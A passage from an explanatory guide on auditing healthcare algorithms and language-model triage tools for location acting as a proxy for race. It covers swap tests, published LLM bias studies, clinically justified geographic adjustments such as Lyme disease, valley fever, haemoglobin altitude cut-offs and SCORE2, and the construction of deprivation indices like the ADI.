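An auditor can look for such features by training a separate model to predict the district from everything the tool still uses, then investigating the best predictors. The auditor should remove these in groups as well as one at a time, because if distance and insurance each reveal the district, removing only one may change nothing.

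If a gap remains after the model is retrained without location, the model may be inferring location from other inputs, but sparse records or a biased label could also cause the gap. One useful check is whether equally ill patients in the two districts still get different scores, though this requires a measure of illness that is equally reliable in both. Whether a hospital should remove location permanently is a separate decision.

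### Training with and without race

To investigate why the tool uses location, an auditor can train one model without race and another with it, then compare how much each relies on location. If location matters much less in the model with race, it was probably standing in for race. Tschantz traces this test to omitted-variable bias, in which a model attributes the effect of a missing feature to one it includes.

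We can compare two hypothetical versions of the town. In the first, South has too few clinics, so only half the people in need there receive care, whatever their group. In the second, both districts have equally good clinics, but doctors in each district miss 37.5% of the people in need from group B and nobody from group A. The label in both versions is whether a person received care. The table shows how much living in South lowers the predicted chance of care for someone in need.

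| Why people go without care | Model without group | Model with group |
|---|---|---|
| Too few clinics in South | 50 points | 50 points |
| Doctors miss people in group B | 23 points | 0 points |

In both versions, location predicts group, and the model that isn't given group uses location. Location stands in for group only in the version where doctors overlook people in group B. But a tool that selected people in need at the predicted rates would have a recall gap of 31 points in the town with too few clinics and 14 points in the other. Showing that location stands in for race is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a racial group suffers. The cause of the gap still matters for choosing a remedy, because new clinics in South would do little about doctors who overlook group B in both districts.

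The test can be ambiguous with real data. Tschantz describes two features that predict the outcome equally well. Ridge regression, a common method, gives either feature a weight of 1 when it is used alone and 0.5 when both are used. An auditor could conclude that location was a proxy for race or that race was a proxy for location, depending on which feature came first. Lasso regression might drop either one. The auditor would need other evidence, such as where the clinics are and how long patients wait for an appointment.

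### Swapping the location of a single patient

A swap test runs the same case twice with one detail changed. If the auditor switches the recorded district for each of the town's 1,120 people in need, 390 moderately ill patients from North lose their places and 170 from South gain one. If the auditor changes the patient's race instead, no decisions change, because the tool does not receive race. The tool would therefore pass a swap test on race alone, even though its use of location causes a 31-point racial gap.

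A swap test on location can fail too. If the auditor changes only the ZIP code, the record still contains the distance, insurance and past visits of someone who lives elsewhere. If the tool infers location from those features, its output may not change. The auditor could change all of them together, but would have to decide which differences come from the place and which from the patient's illness.

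The test also can't show which of the two answers is correct. It measures the effect on an individual patient, so to estimate the effect on a racial group, the auditor has to combine the result with data on where the group's members live.

### Location swaps in language models

Swap tests suit large language models, which take a description of the patient and output a suggested triage level. An auditor can add a sentence to the description without access to the model's code. Several experiments in 2026 added a sentence about location.

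In January, *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* reported a test of gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, on 220 emergency visits. The test used 32 pairs of descriptions, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version. Several pairs described location, including area deprivation, neighbourhood income, rural residence and distance from the hospital. About three-quarters of the pairs produced a statistically significant difference in the average triage level. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 32 tests, so some of the descriptions did affect the model's ratings.

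These reactions may not all have been wrong. In the distance pair, one patient arrived within ten minutes of the first symptoms, while the other lived over an hour away and had long travel delays. A triage nurse might reasonably consider how long a patient has been ill. The area-deprivation pair is a cleaner test because it describes only the neighbourhood. Some descriptions also moved the triage level in the same direction in both versions, which suggests that the model was responding to the topic rather than to whether the patient was well or badly off.

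The experiment did not vary race, but the study looked for a link with it. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity. In the hospital data, white patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients at the same triage level, which could push white patients up the ranking. But nurses assigned those levels, so any racial bias in their decisions would affect the comparison.

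An October study, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, used better controls. It tested ten models on 352 children's emergency visits and changed neighbourhood deprivation, neighbourhood income and urban or rural residence, as well as race and other details. The researchers first ran each case five times to see whether the answers were stable. One model gave the same answer all five times in fewer than 4% of cases, so they excluded it from the bias analysis.

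The researchers had trained one of the models, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, specifically for triage. It moved 5.1% of the children (about 18) to a less urgent level when the added phrase described a low-deprivation neighbourhood, and 1.1% (about 4) when it described a high-deprivation one. The original version moved 13.6% and 7.4%, respectively. Both versions downgraded more children when the phrase described a better-off area, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore neighbourhood.

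Adding almost any phrase can change a model's answer. When the researchers wrote that a patient spoke English, the original model changed the triage level in 19% of cases. An auditor should so compare the two neighbourhoods with each other, not just with a case that mentions neither. A model that never changes its answer could also seem fair because it ignores new information. The researchers checked for this by adding serious symptoms. When they wrote that a child was having a seizure, the specially trained model moved every case to a more urgent level.

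These phrases describe a neighbourhood openly, whereas Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, used only a ZIP code. Wong tested three more recent commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Every patient had the same complaint, a two-week headache with blurred vision and morning nausea, which can indicate raised pressure inside the skull. Wong chose a richer and a poorer ZIP code in each of six metropolitan areas and counted how often each model sent the patient to an emergency department.

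| Model | Poorer minus richer ZIP codes | Pairs in which the poorer ZIP code had the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +11.4 points | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +2.0 points | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.1 points | 0 of 6 |

Gemini sent patients from the poorer ZIP codes to an emergency department 75.1% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the richer ones. GPT's difference was statistically significant when Wong pooled the pairs, but it varied too much between pairs to count as a reliable effect. All three models responded to explicit statements of the patient's circumstances, such as having no insurance. A model that ignores a ZIP code may therefore still react to a description of the same neighbourhood.

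Gemini's explanations would not have revealed the gap, because none of 2,100 responses to prompts with a ZIP code mentioned location, income, cost or access to care. Telling Gemini to ignore where the patient lived cut the gap to 5.8 points overall, but widened it in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The model's advice might reflect an assumption that people in poorer areas would struggle to see a specialist, in which case sending them to an emergency department could be sensible. Wong takes this objection seriously but points out that a ZIP code doesn't show whether a particular patient has a doctor. The stronger reply is that these symptoms need urgent attention in anyone. The model sent 64% of patients from richer areas to an emergency department, and better access to specialists doesn't justify failing to send the rest.

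Wong's experiment is good evidence that Gemini 3.5 Flash used location, but it is not evidence that the model did so because location predicts race, since the ZIP codes in each pair could also differ in racial make-up and population density. If the two racial groups were split between areas in the same way as the people in need in the invented town, an 11.4-point difference between areas would produce a 7-point difference between groups, in favour of the group concentrated in the poorer area. An auditor could separate income from race by comparing ZIP codes with similar incomes but different racial make-up, and then the reverse. The experiment also used one set of symptoms and did not test the companies' largest models, so results may differ for other cases or models.

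A model may also infer location when nobody provides it. Wong's earlier paper, *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), found that a commercial model changed its advice with the language of the prompt, even when the clinical content was identical. The model appeared to infer the patient's country from the language and apply local medical customs, which deleting the address from a record would not prevent. Wong tested this explanation by stating the location outright, and recommends that developers do the same.

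Researchers may eventually be able to look inside the model to see why it uses location. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) compared how language models represent explicit racial labels and indirect cues such as country or language. The two activated partly overlapping sets of internal units, but with different meanings. A place could therefore plausibly activate some of the same units as a racial label. But the experiment did not test neighbourhoods or triage, and an overlap would not prove that those units changed a patient's priority.

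### Swaps of race and other details

Other experiments don't vary location, so a good result in them can't rule out that a tool uses it. For example, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) audits 24 model configurations by changing the patient's race and sex. Some prompts state both, and others give only a name that suggests them. An audit of location also needs to distinguish between describing a poor neighbourhood and giving only its ZIP code.

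In October 2026, UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* described an experiment on stigmatising details, such as psychiatric history and frequent emergency visits. The researchers used hospital records from California and Massachusetts to pair patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. They asked three open models which patient should have priority, then added a detail to see whether the choice changed. Because they knew which patient had deteriorated, they could identify harmful changes, which most swap tests can't do.

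*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports the main results of 221,556 comparisons. When the patient who later deteriorated was described as a frequent visitor, the model switched its choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies had the same effect in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance caused no consistent harm.

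That result is reassuring about the direct effect of a racial label, but not about proxies. In the data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients averaged nearly twice as many emergency visits as white patients. If staff therefore describe more Black patients as frequent visitors, a model could pass the race swap and still move more of them down the queue. People in a district with few clinics may also rely on the emergency department, so location could affect the ranking in the same way. The experiment did not measure either effect. It also compared patients two at a time, while a hospital has to rank a whole waiting room.

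Hospitals may also use a team of models that discusses a case before choosing a level. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested such teams on 120 emergency cases. Each team consisted of five copies of the same model, and they tried five models and four ways of sharing information. They varied the patient's race and, in a separate test, sex, but not location. On average, every combination of model and sharing method gave the Black version of a patient a slightly more urgent level than the white version. The largest average difference was 0.07 of a triage level, the same as moving 7 patients in 100 by one level.

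The paper argues that such teams can pass an audit while treating patients unequally. For race, this applies to audits that examine only one version of each patient, where every decision may look reasonable. The individual models failed a race-swap test before any discussion, when changing the patient's race altered the triage level in 6% to 11% of readings. The result for sex is closer to a hidden team effect. Under one arrangement, a difference in imaging that favoured men appeared during the discussion, but not in the separate models' readings or the team's final decision. However, this result rests on ten cases in which the gap changed.

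Wang, Wang and Yang deleted every reference to race before the final step, but the gap barely changed because the models' earlier recommendations already reflected race. Similarly, if one model reads an address and passes on a suggested triage level, deleting the address afterwards may not undo its effect. An auditor should therefore change the address in the original record, run the whole system again and compare the final triage levels that reach the nurse.

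## Deciding whether a geographic adjustment is clinically justified

Suppose an auditor has shown that a tool uses location and that this causes a gap between racial groups. It doesn't follow that the tool should ignore location, because doctors sometimes have good medical reasons to treat patients from different places differently. A geographic adjustment is a deliberate change to a score, cut-off or priority because of where the patient lives. An auditor can ask five questions about it:

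1. Does the place change the risk of disease, the meaning of a measurement or the benefit of treatment?
2. Could staff get the same information from a direct question or a test?
3. Does the effect of place remain once the tool has the patient's individual data?
4. Does the evidence for the effect come from something other than records of who received care?
5. Who bears the errors when the adjustment is wrong?

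If the answer to question 1 is no, the adjustment has no clinical justification, whatever its other merits. The remaining questions call for judgement.

An expert panel considered a similar problem for race. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, concluded that including race in a prediction model may be justified if its effect is statistically robust, clinically meaningful and not captured by other information staff can obtain. The panel set that standard for decisions a patient shares with a doctor, such as whether to have a biopsy, where the patient mainly wants an accurate estimate. When a score rations scarce care, every patient wants to rank high, and the panel warned that even the most accurate model may distribute care unfairly.

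The same standard suits location, except that a place can make people ill directly. The panel held that race affects health only indirectly, through racism or as a stand-in for unmeasured causes.

### Infections that depend on region

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection that people catch from ticks, so the risk depends on whether infected ticks live nearby. In 2022, the median incidence was 68.3 cases per 100,000 people in high-incidence states and 0.52 in the others, according to Kugeler, Earley and colleagues (2024), in *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition*. Part of this difference arises because, since 2022, high-incidence states have reported cases on laboratory evidence alone, while the others also need evidence of symptoms. But the ratio was already more than 60 to 1 in 2017–2019.

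US doctors use this difference openly. In *2020 Guidelines for the Prevention, Diagnosis and Treatment of Lyme Disease*, Lantos, Rumbaugh and colleagues (2020) recommend diagnosing Lyme disease from its typical spreading rash, without a laboratory test, if the patient may have been exposed to ticks in an area where the disease is endemic (regularly present). A lone star tick bite can lead to a similar rash but a different illness, for which they make no recommendation for or against antibiotics. They recommend a preventive dose of antibiotic after a tick bite only if the tick belongs to a species that carries Lyme disease, was attached for at least 36 hours and bit the patient in a highly endemic area.

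The answers to most of the five questions support using location here. Location changes the probability of disease, and a patient's age or blood pressure doesn't provide the same information. A blood test is little help at the rash stage, because the body needs time to produce detectable antibodies. Researchers can also measure the risk by testing ticks, so the evidence need not depend on which residents see a doctor. But a home address only approximates the relevant location, since the guideline depends on where the tick bit the patient.

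Valley fever, or coccidioidomycosis, is a fungal infection that people catch by inhaling spores, mostly in Arizona and California. It often looks like ordinary pneumonia, so many patients first get antibiotics that don't work on a fungus. CDC's *Testing Algorithm for Coccidioidomycosis* advises doctors to consider testing at the first visit for pneumonia patients who "live in or recently traveled to" the deserts of south-central Arizona or California's San Joaquin Valley. In other endemic areas, doctors can consider testing if antibiotics have failed.

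The estimated share of pneumonia cases caused by coccidioidomycosis in the most affected areas is high enough to justify early testing. *Improving Coccidioidomycosis Testing for Emergency Department Patients With Suspect Community-Acquired Pneumonia* cites a range of 17.3% to 26.0% for pneumonia caught outside hospital. The trade outlet Respiratory Therapy reports on a Mayo Clinic study of 1,141 people hospitalised with pneumonia in Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2024–25. Doctors tested about three-quarters of them for the infection, and a lower share, 9.8% of those tests, came back positive.

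### A rule that follows risk and fails the limit

Bayes' rule shows why the same symptom can justify treatment in one district and not in another. Suppose an infection is endemic in the invented town's North district, where 10% of patients who come in with a fever have it. In South, 0.5% do. Doctors look for a sign that appears in 50% of infected patients and 10% of the others. Its likelihood ratio is 50% ÷ 10% = 5, and Bayes' rule says:

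odds after finding the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 0.5% |
| Odds before | 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111 | 0.005 ÷ 0.995 = 0.005 |
| Odds after | 0.556 | 0.025 |
| Probability after (odds ÷ (1 + odds)) | 36% | 2.5% |

If treatment does more good than harm above a probability of 10%, doctors should treat a patient with the sign in North but not a patient with the same sign in South.

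Suppose 10,000 patients all have the sign and are spread across groups and districts like the town's population. Doctors treat 7,000 of the 8,000 in group A (87.5%) and 500 of the 2,000 in group B (25%). The selection-rate ratio is 0.29, far below the 0.8 that the four-fifths test requires. The care-management tool that excluded South entirely had a ratio of 0.46, so it does better on this test than a rule that follows risk.

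A 10-point limit on differences in recall also wrongly flags the adjustment, because doctors treat 99% of infected patients in group A and 83% in group B, a gap of 16 points. Only calibration shows that the estimates are sound. In both groups, 36% of patients with the sign in North are infected, compared with 2.5% in South.

Recall can differ between groups simply because their risks differ, as in lung cancer screening. In a simulation by Ladin and colleagues, a 10% cut-off gave a recall of 42% in one group and 78% in the other, although calibration was perfect in both.

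Doctors could get a perfect ratio of 1.00 by ignoring location. The average probability of infection among all 10,000 patients is 27%, so they would treat everyone, including 2,500 people in South of whom only 61 are infected. Just reaching the four-fifths limit would mean treating 900 more people from group B in South, of whom about 22 are infected.

The location rule leaves those 61 infected people untreated, 37 of them in group B, and leads doctors to treat about 4,800 uninfected people in North, mostly in group A. Whether these errors are acceptable depends on how quickly the infection becomes dangerous. If a missed case can wait a few days, doctors can ask patients in South to come back if they get worse, but if it can kill within hours, the 10% cut-off is too high for both districts.

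### Altitude and the meaning of a blood test

Altitude changes what a measurement means. Haemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, and doctors diagnose anaemia when its concentration is too low. People who live in thin mountain air make more of it, so a reading that is healthy at sea level can hide anaemia high up. WHO (2024), in *Guideline on haemoglobin cutoffs to define anaemia in individuals and populations*, recommends subtracting an amount that depends on the elevation of the patient's home in metres:

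adjustment (g/L) = 0.0056384 × elevation + 0.0000003 × elevation²

A woman who isn't pregnant has anaemia if her haemoglobin is below 120 g/L, so a woman with a reading of 125 at sea level is not anaemic. At 2,200 metres, the altitude adjustment lowers the same reading by 14 g/L to 111, which is in the range for mild anaemia.

WHO adjusts haemoglobin cut-offs for altitude, which raises haemoglobin through a known mechanism and is easy to look up for any town. It decided against a similar adjustment for race or ancestry because it judged the evidence insufficient and the adjustment too complex to apply, although studies have reported average haemoglobin about 10 g/L lower in Black people than in white people. Some of that difference may be genetic, but poor nutrition and infection also lower haemoglobin, so a lower cut-off for Black patients could leave treatable anaemia undiagnosed.

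A clinically justified adjustment can still be the wrong size. WHO's previous haemoglobin adjustment for elevation, from 2001, relied on small and unrepresentative samples. Teply, Bhutta and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of changes in WHO haemoglobin elevation adjustment guidelines*, applied the old and new adjustments to the same survey data. The new one raised the estimated global prevalence of anaemia in 2023 from 24.0% to 26.4%, an increase of 198 million cases. The largest increases were at elevations between 500 and 2,000 metres, including parts of eastern sub-Saharan Africa and Central and South America. A tool that still uses the 2001 adjustment would miss many anaemic patients there.

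The errors may also be larger for some mountain populations than for others. The data for elevations above 3,000 metres come mainly from Central and South America. WHO accepts that adjustments tailored to region or ethnicity may be warranted above 2,500 metres.

### Travel time in heart attacks and strokes

In some emergencies, distance changes how much a treatment can help. When a clot completely blocks a heart artery, doctors prefer to reopen it with a catheter, which only some hospitals can do. US guidelines recommend a clot-dissolving drug instead if that procedure would start more than 120 minutes after first medical contact. Doctors face a similar choice with some strokes, between a nearby hospital that can give a drug and a distant one that can also remove the clot. Two patients with the same kind of heart attack may therefore rightly get different treatments because of where they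 are.

A home ZIP code is a poor measure of travel time to hospital because the journey starts where the patient falls ill. An ambulance service can estimate the driving time for each call, allowing for traffic and the nearest hospital with a free team. This estimate can almost completely replace the home address.

Delay reduces the benefit of the catheter procedure whatever its cause, so the fact that travel time measures access to care doesn't count against using it here, as it usually would for a feature. The same reasoning would not justify a tool that gave patients from a remote district low priority because it had learned from past transfers that they rarely go to the specialist hospital.

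A correct choice for each patient can still leave a district with second-best treatment for decades. If most residents belong to one racial group, that is a serious inequality, but sending patients too far for treatment would make it worse. The remedy is a closer catheter unit or faster transport.

### The European regions in SCORE2

The case for geographic adjustment is less clear in SCORE2, a European heart-risk score. It uses age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol to estimate the chance that a healthy person aged 40 to 69 will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Its developers calibrated the result to four regions according to national death rates from cardiovascular disease.

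Region makes a large difference to estimated risk. *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* gives the example of a 50-year-old smoker with a systolic blood pressure of 140 mmHg and fixed cholesterol values. The estimated risk for a man is 5.9% in a low-risk country and 14.0% in a very-high-risk one, and for a woman it is 4.2% and 13.7%. High risk now starts at 10%, according to the European Atherosclerosis Society's page on the updated guidance, *SCORE2 & SCORE2-OP*, so region alone moves both patients into the high-risk category.

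Cardiovascular risk differs by country. *Beyond SCORE2* (Brie, Mornoș and colleagues, 2026) reports 787 deaths from circulatory disease per 100,000 people in Romania in 2023, compared with 163 in France. A score without regions would tend to underestimate risk in Romania and overestimate it in France. The five individual inputs leave out a great deal, and the region probably stands in for much of this, such as diet, inherited risk and the quality of medical care.

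Brie and colleagues, who work in Romania, object to applying a national average to individuals. They note that about 3.15 million Romanians live in other EU countries, where doctors use another region's calibration for them. They say these emigrants keep the same genetics, lifestyle and course of disease. That probably goes too far, since people may eat, smoke and see doctors differently after they move. But a 50-year-old who left Romania last month still carries decades of accumulated risk, and a score calibrated for the new country will probably underestimate it.

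Brie and colleagues propose keeping SCORE2 as a starting point and adding information about the patient. Every adult would have one blood test for lipoprotein(a), an inherited risk factor, and some would have scans to look for early artery disease. These direct tests would replace part of the regional effect. Brie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the combined method, so the proposal supports collecting better data but not dropping the regions now.

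The errors may be largest where heart disease is most common. *Validation of SCORE2 on a sample from the Russian population* notes that the developers trained the model mostly on populations at low or moderate risk. They used regional death and incidence data to correct the average risk elsewhere, but this correction doesn't show whether smoking or high blood pressure adds the same relative risk in every region. In April 2026, the European Society of Cardiology said researchers must recalibrate and validate such models with local data before doctors use them in other parts of the world.

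### Neighbourhood deprivation in QRISK3 and PREVENT

QRISK3, a heart-risk score that doctors in the UK use, adjusts for much smaller areas than SCORE2 by including a deprivation score for the patient's postcode. Deprivation still helps predict heart disease when the model also includes many individual features, such as ethnicity, smoking, blood pressure, diabetes and kidney disease, so it does better than SCORE2's regions on the question about individual data. The model's outcome label includes hospital admissions and deaths as well as diagnoses by family doctors, so it depends less on regular visits, but it still depends partly on access to care.

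Under English guidance, doctors should offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, when a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 10%. If living in a deprived area multiplies a patient's estimated risk by 1.15, the adjustment changes the decision only for patients whose estimate would otherwise be between 8.7% and 10%. An auditor should count these patients, because an adjustment can be statistically significant and still affect hardly anyone's care. Ladin and colleagues similarly argue that including race can substantially improve a model's accuracy while adding only modest clinical benefit.

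In the United States, the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations leave out race, and doctors can choose whether to include a deprivation index based on the patient's ZIP code. This lets a clinic leave out a term it distrusts, but two clinics can then calculate different risks for the same patient. An auditor has to find out whether the hospital's software uses the index and whether staff enter a ZIP code for every patient.

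A patient's postcode can't show whether that patient is poor. A well-off person in a deprived area may get a statin slightly early, and a poor person in a wealthy area may get one late. Questions about income, housing or work would be more precise, but some patients won't answer them and many clinics don't ask. Using postcodes seems defensible for a cheap drug that isn't scarce, because treating one patient takes nothing from another. When treatment is scarce, using deprivation to decide who gets it needs a stronger argument.

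The direction of the adjustment also depends on what the model predicts. QRISK3 raises the priority of people in deprived areas because they have more heart disease. A model that predicts years of life gained from treatment could lower their priority, because they die earlier from other causes. Coots and colleagues describe this concern in lung cancer screening, where one model predicts life-years gained. Black people have a shorter average life expectancy, which researchers link to conditions such as income and geography. The model may be accurate about who gains the most years, but using it to ration care would give people lower priority because they already have shorter life expectancies.

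### ZIP codes and missed appointments

The case for a geographic adjustment is weakest in scheduling. Clinics lose time when patients don't turn up, so some use software to predict who will miss an appointment and then book a second patient into the same slot. A ZIP code can improve the prediction because it carries information about bus routes, working hours and child care.

The prediction that a patient will miss an appointment isn't based on anything about their illness. Living in a certain ZIP code doesn't make an appointment less useful, and someone who often misses appointments may need the next one more. Attendance, the label the model predicts, is a measure of access to care. Staff could also ask patients whether they have transport and can get time off work.

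Suppose that in the invented town, patients miss 10% of appointments in North and 25% in South, whichever group they belong to, and the clinic books two patients into every South slot. Both will turn up 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), so in more than half of these slots, someone will have to wait or both visits will be rushed. If everyone has one appointment, 71% of the visits that group B attends will be in double-booked slots, compared with 11% of group A's. Although the prediction is accurate, most people in South are reliable and still get worse care because their neighbours miss appointments.

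The clinic could use the same prediction to offer lifts, evening appointments or phone calls. As in the Chicago length-of-stay case, the harm depends on what staff do with the prediction. The ZIP code would still have no clinical justification, but a wrong prediction would lead to an unnecessary offer of a lift instead of a crowded appointment.

### Travellers, untested districts and old maps

Even a justified location term may entrench disadvantage. If doctors rarely suspect a disease in a district, they rarely test for it, and the few recorded cases then seem to confirm that it is rare there. Doctors can also easily miss the disease in residents who caught it elsewhere and in the first patients in a newly affected area.

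*Off the Map*, a ten-year review of valley fever in southeastern Michigan, found that every patient had visited or lived in a known endemic area. One patient's first notes didn't mention travel, and doctors took a fuller history only after treatment for bacterial pneumonia had failed. A tool that used only the Michigan address would miss this history every time.

Asking about travel can solve much of this. Suppose that 4% of the patients with fever in South had recently been in North, and that their prevalence was therefore 10%, the same as North's. These travelers would account for four-fifths of South's infections. A rule based on home address would miss all of the infected travelers, while a rule based on recent exposure would identify travelers as high-risk and still spare most of South unnecessary treatment. CDC and Lantos and colleagues both word their advice in terms of exposure, so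 a developer who uses ZIP code instead makes the rule worse than the guidance.

Undertesting is harder to correct. Tartof, Benedict and colleagues (2018), in *Testing for Coccidioidomycosis among Community-Acquired Pneumonia Patients, Southern California, USA*, found that doctors tested only 6% of 33,756 outpatients with pneumonia in 2011 for valley fever within a year. Among those tested, the odds of a positive result were 2.8 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, 3.6 times as high for Filipino patients and 1.8 times as high for Hispanic patients. These groups may have had more exposure, perhaps through outdoor work, which the researchers couldn't measure, or doctors may have waited for stronger signs before testing them. Either way, recorded cases probably understate the disease, and the shortfall may be larger in these groups.

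Doctors can be slow to diagnose coccidioidomycosis even in places officially labeled endemic. *Frequency and Duration of Diagnostic Delays Associated with Coccidioidomycosis* (Barber, Arakkal and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims from 26,905 patients to estimate that about 60% had at least one earlier visit at which doctors could have made the diagnosis (70% in Arizona and 56% elsewhere). Patients who used rural clinics had 1.27 times the odds of such a missed opportunity, but the confidence interval (1.04 to 1.60) means the difference could be very small.

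Undertesting could make the rule give the wrong decision in the invented town. Suppose the true prevalence in South is 4%, but doctors diagnose only one case in eight. The records show 0.5%, so the rule leaves patients with the sign untreated, although their real probability of infection is 17%. To find the true prevalence, the town would have to test a random sample of patients with fever in South, whether or not their doctors suspect the infection. Health systems can also test more patients routinely. According to *When should coccidioidomycosis be in the differential?*, one Arizona system increased testing of pneumonia patients in its urgent care clinics from under 2% to over 40%.

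Maps can also be out of date, or reflect how cases are reported more than how common the disease is. Massachusetts reported an average of 144 Lyme cases a year in 2017–2019 and 5,052 in 2022, mainly because the reporting rules changed. A tool that relied on the earlier counts would have put the state's risk below Indiana's. Kugeler and colleagues warn against detailed comparisons between the two periods.

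Official categories can also lag behind the actual spread of a disease. Michigan Public's *Michigan Lyme disease cases nearly quadrupled between 2022 and 2025* (2026) reports that Michigan has become a high-incidence state for the first time. A state qualifies only after it has had more than 10 cases per 100,000 people for at least three consecutive years, so residents can face a high risk for some time before it is reclassified.

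In *Southward Expansion of Ixodes scapularis (Blacklegged) Tick Pathogens*, Sweeney, Bullock and colleagues (2026) found the Lyme bacterium in 19 of 48 adult blacklegged ticks from Biltmore Forest, North Carolina. The sample was small, but the rate of about 40% is similar to that in regions where Lyme disease is endemic, and southern Appalachia doesn't yet count as one. A doctor who strictly followed a map of endemic regions might refuse a preventive antibiotic to someone there with a high-risk bite. The researchers came because residents had noticed more illness and set up a task force. A community with less time or money might have waited longer for an investigation.

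Removing location would avoid these errors but cause others. According to the CDC, a common antibody test for valley fever is falsely positive in 4% to 32% of people without the disease. The Michigan hospital in *Off the Map* saw one to three new valley fever patients a year, so if it tested everyone with pneumonia, nearly all the positive results would be false.

A better answer is to keep the term and make it easy to correct. The developer can record the map's date and source, set a review date and let staff enter a recent exposure that overrides the address. They can also store an estimated prevalence for each area instead of a yes-or-no label. In the invented town, the right decision for a patient with the sign changes when prevalence reaches about 2.2%, which could happen in South long before anyone declared the disease endemic there.

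## Choosing and using a deprivation index

Hospitals rarely have data on local need as good as the tick surveys behind Lyme disease advice. Many use a deprivation index instead, because they can look up the score from a patient's address. Heart-risk calculators use an index to improve predictions, while other programmes use one to decide who gets a scarce vaccine, drug or payment. The choice of index matters a great deal because two indices can rank the same street very differently.

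### What goes into the ADI

The health researcher Gopal Singh developed the Area Deprivation Index in 2003 from the 1990 US census. As Stanford's *Reproducible Area Deprivation Index (ReADI)* explains, Singh started with 21 measures and ran a factor analysis, which looks for a common pattern behind several measures. The 17 that followed the main pattern most closely went into the index:

- **Income:** median family income, the ratio of low-income to high-income households, families below the poverty line, and people below 150% of that line.
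- **Work and education:** unemployment, white-collar jobs, adults with less than nine years of schooling, and adults with a high-school diploma.
- **Housing:** median home value, median rent, median mortgage payment, homes whose owners live in them, and homes without complete plumbing.
- **Households:** single parents, no car, no telephone, and more than one person per room.

The factor analysis also gave each measure a weight. Measures of hardship have positive weights and measures of prosperity have negative ones, so a higher score means more deprivation:

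raw score = sum of (weight × value) over the 17 measures

A team at the University of Wisconsin later adapted the index to census block groups, which have 600 to 3,000 residents, and publishes it on a website called the Neighborhood Atlas. The data now come from five years of the American Community Survey, a large census questionnaire. The Atlas gives each block group a national percentile from 1 to 100 and a decile within its state from 1 to 10, but not a raw score. Higher numbers mean more deprivation. A poor neighbourhood in a rich state can be in that state's most deprived decile without being near the most deprived end of the national ranking.

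Wisconsin's Center for Health Disparities Research warns in *About the Neighborhood Atlas® and Area Deprivation Index (ADI)* that nobody has validated linking ADI values to ZIP codes or other larger areas. A triage tool that has only a five-digit ZIP code therefore can't use the index properly.

### Two rivals

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention created the Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) to find communities that would need help in a disaster or an outbreak. Abdul-Mutakabbir (2025), in *Area-based Deprivation Indices and Healthcare-Associated Infections*, compares its contents with those of the ADI. The Robert Graham Center's Social Deprivation Index (SDI) is simpler. *Comparison of Community-Level and Patient-Level Social Risk Data* lists its seven inputs.

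| | ADI | SVI | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | 17 | 16 | 7 |
| Inputs | Income, work, education, housing costs, household conditions | Poverty, insurance, age, disability, language, housing type, minority status | Poverty, education, single parents, renting, crowding, no car, adults without jobs |
| Area | Block group | Census tract, county or postal area | Census tract |
| Uses race | No | Yes | No |

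A census tract usually has 1,200 to 8,000 residents and contains one or more block groups.

The SVI includes the share of residents who belong to racial and ethnic minorities. If two tracts have the same poverty, housing and age structure, the one with the larger minority share gets the higher score. A hospital that adds the SVI to a triage tool therefore adds the racial make-up of each patient's neighbourhood, even if the documentation lists only "social vulnerability". The hospital may want this, but an auditor should know about it. The SVI also has a separate score for each theme, so a hospital could use the socioeconomic score alone.

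The ADI and SDI leave race out, but either can still act as a proxy for it.

### Why housing prices dominate the ADI

The 17 measures come in different units. Some are shares between 0 and 1, while home values run to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The usual remedy is to standardise each measure before applying the weights:

standardised value = (value − national average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely areas differ. After standardization, a value of 1 is one standard deviation from the average on every measure, and a weight of 0.10 counts for twice as much as a weight of 0.05.

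Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, tested whether the Atlas standardises its values. Petterson used census data for 2020 to calculate the index for about 236,000 block groups, once with standardised values and once without. The version without standardisation matched the published percentiles to within one percentile, with a correlation above 0.9999. The standardised version had a correlation of only 0.72 with them.

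The measures in dollars make up almost all of the raw score. In Petterson's example, a block group has a median home value of $96,800, a median income of $36,854 and unemployment of 11%. Home value contributes −6,660 to the raw score, income −3,601 and unemployment 0.01. Home value and income make up 98.8% of the total, while the 13 measures that are not in dollars together make up less than 0.01%. Raising the share of families in poverty from 0% to 100% would move the raw score by 0.098, as much as a $1.42 fall in the median home value.

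The invented town can show how this reverses a ranking. Suppose South is close to the centre, where most residents rent and the few owner-occupied homes are expensive. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses only the ADI's weights for family poverty (0.0977) and home value (−0.0688). It assumes that poverty averages 12% nationally with a standard deviation of 12 points, and that home values average $300,000 with a standard deviation of $250,000.

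| | Families in poverty | Median home value | Score from raw values | Score from standardised values |
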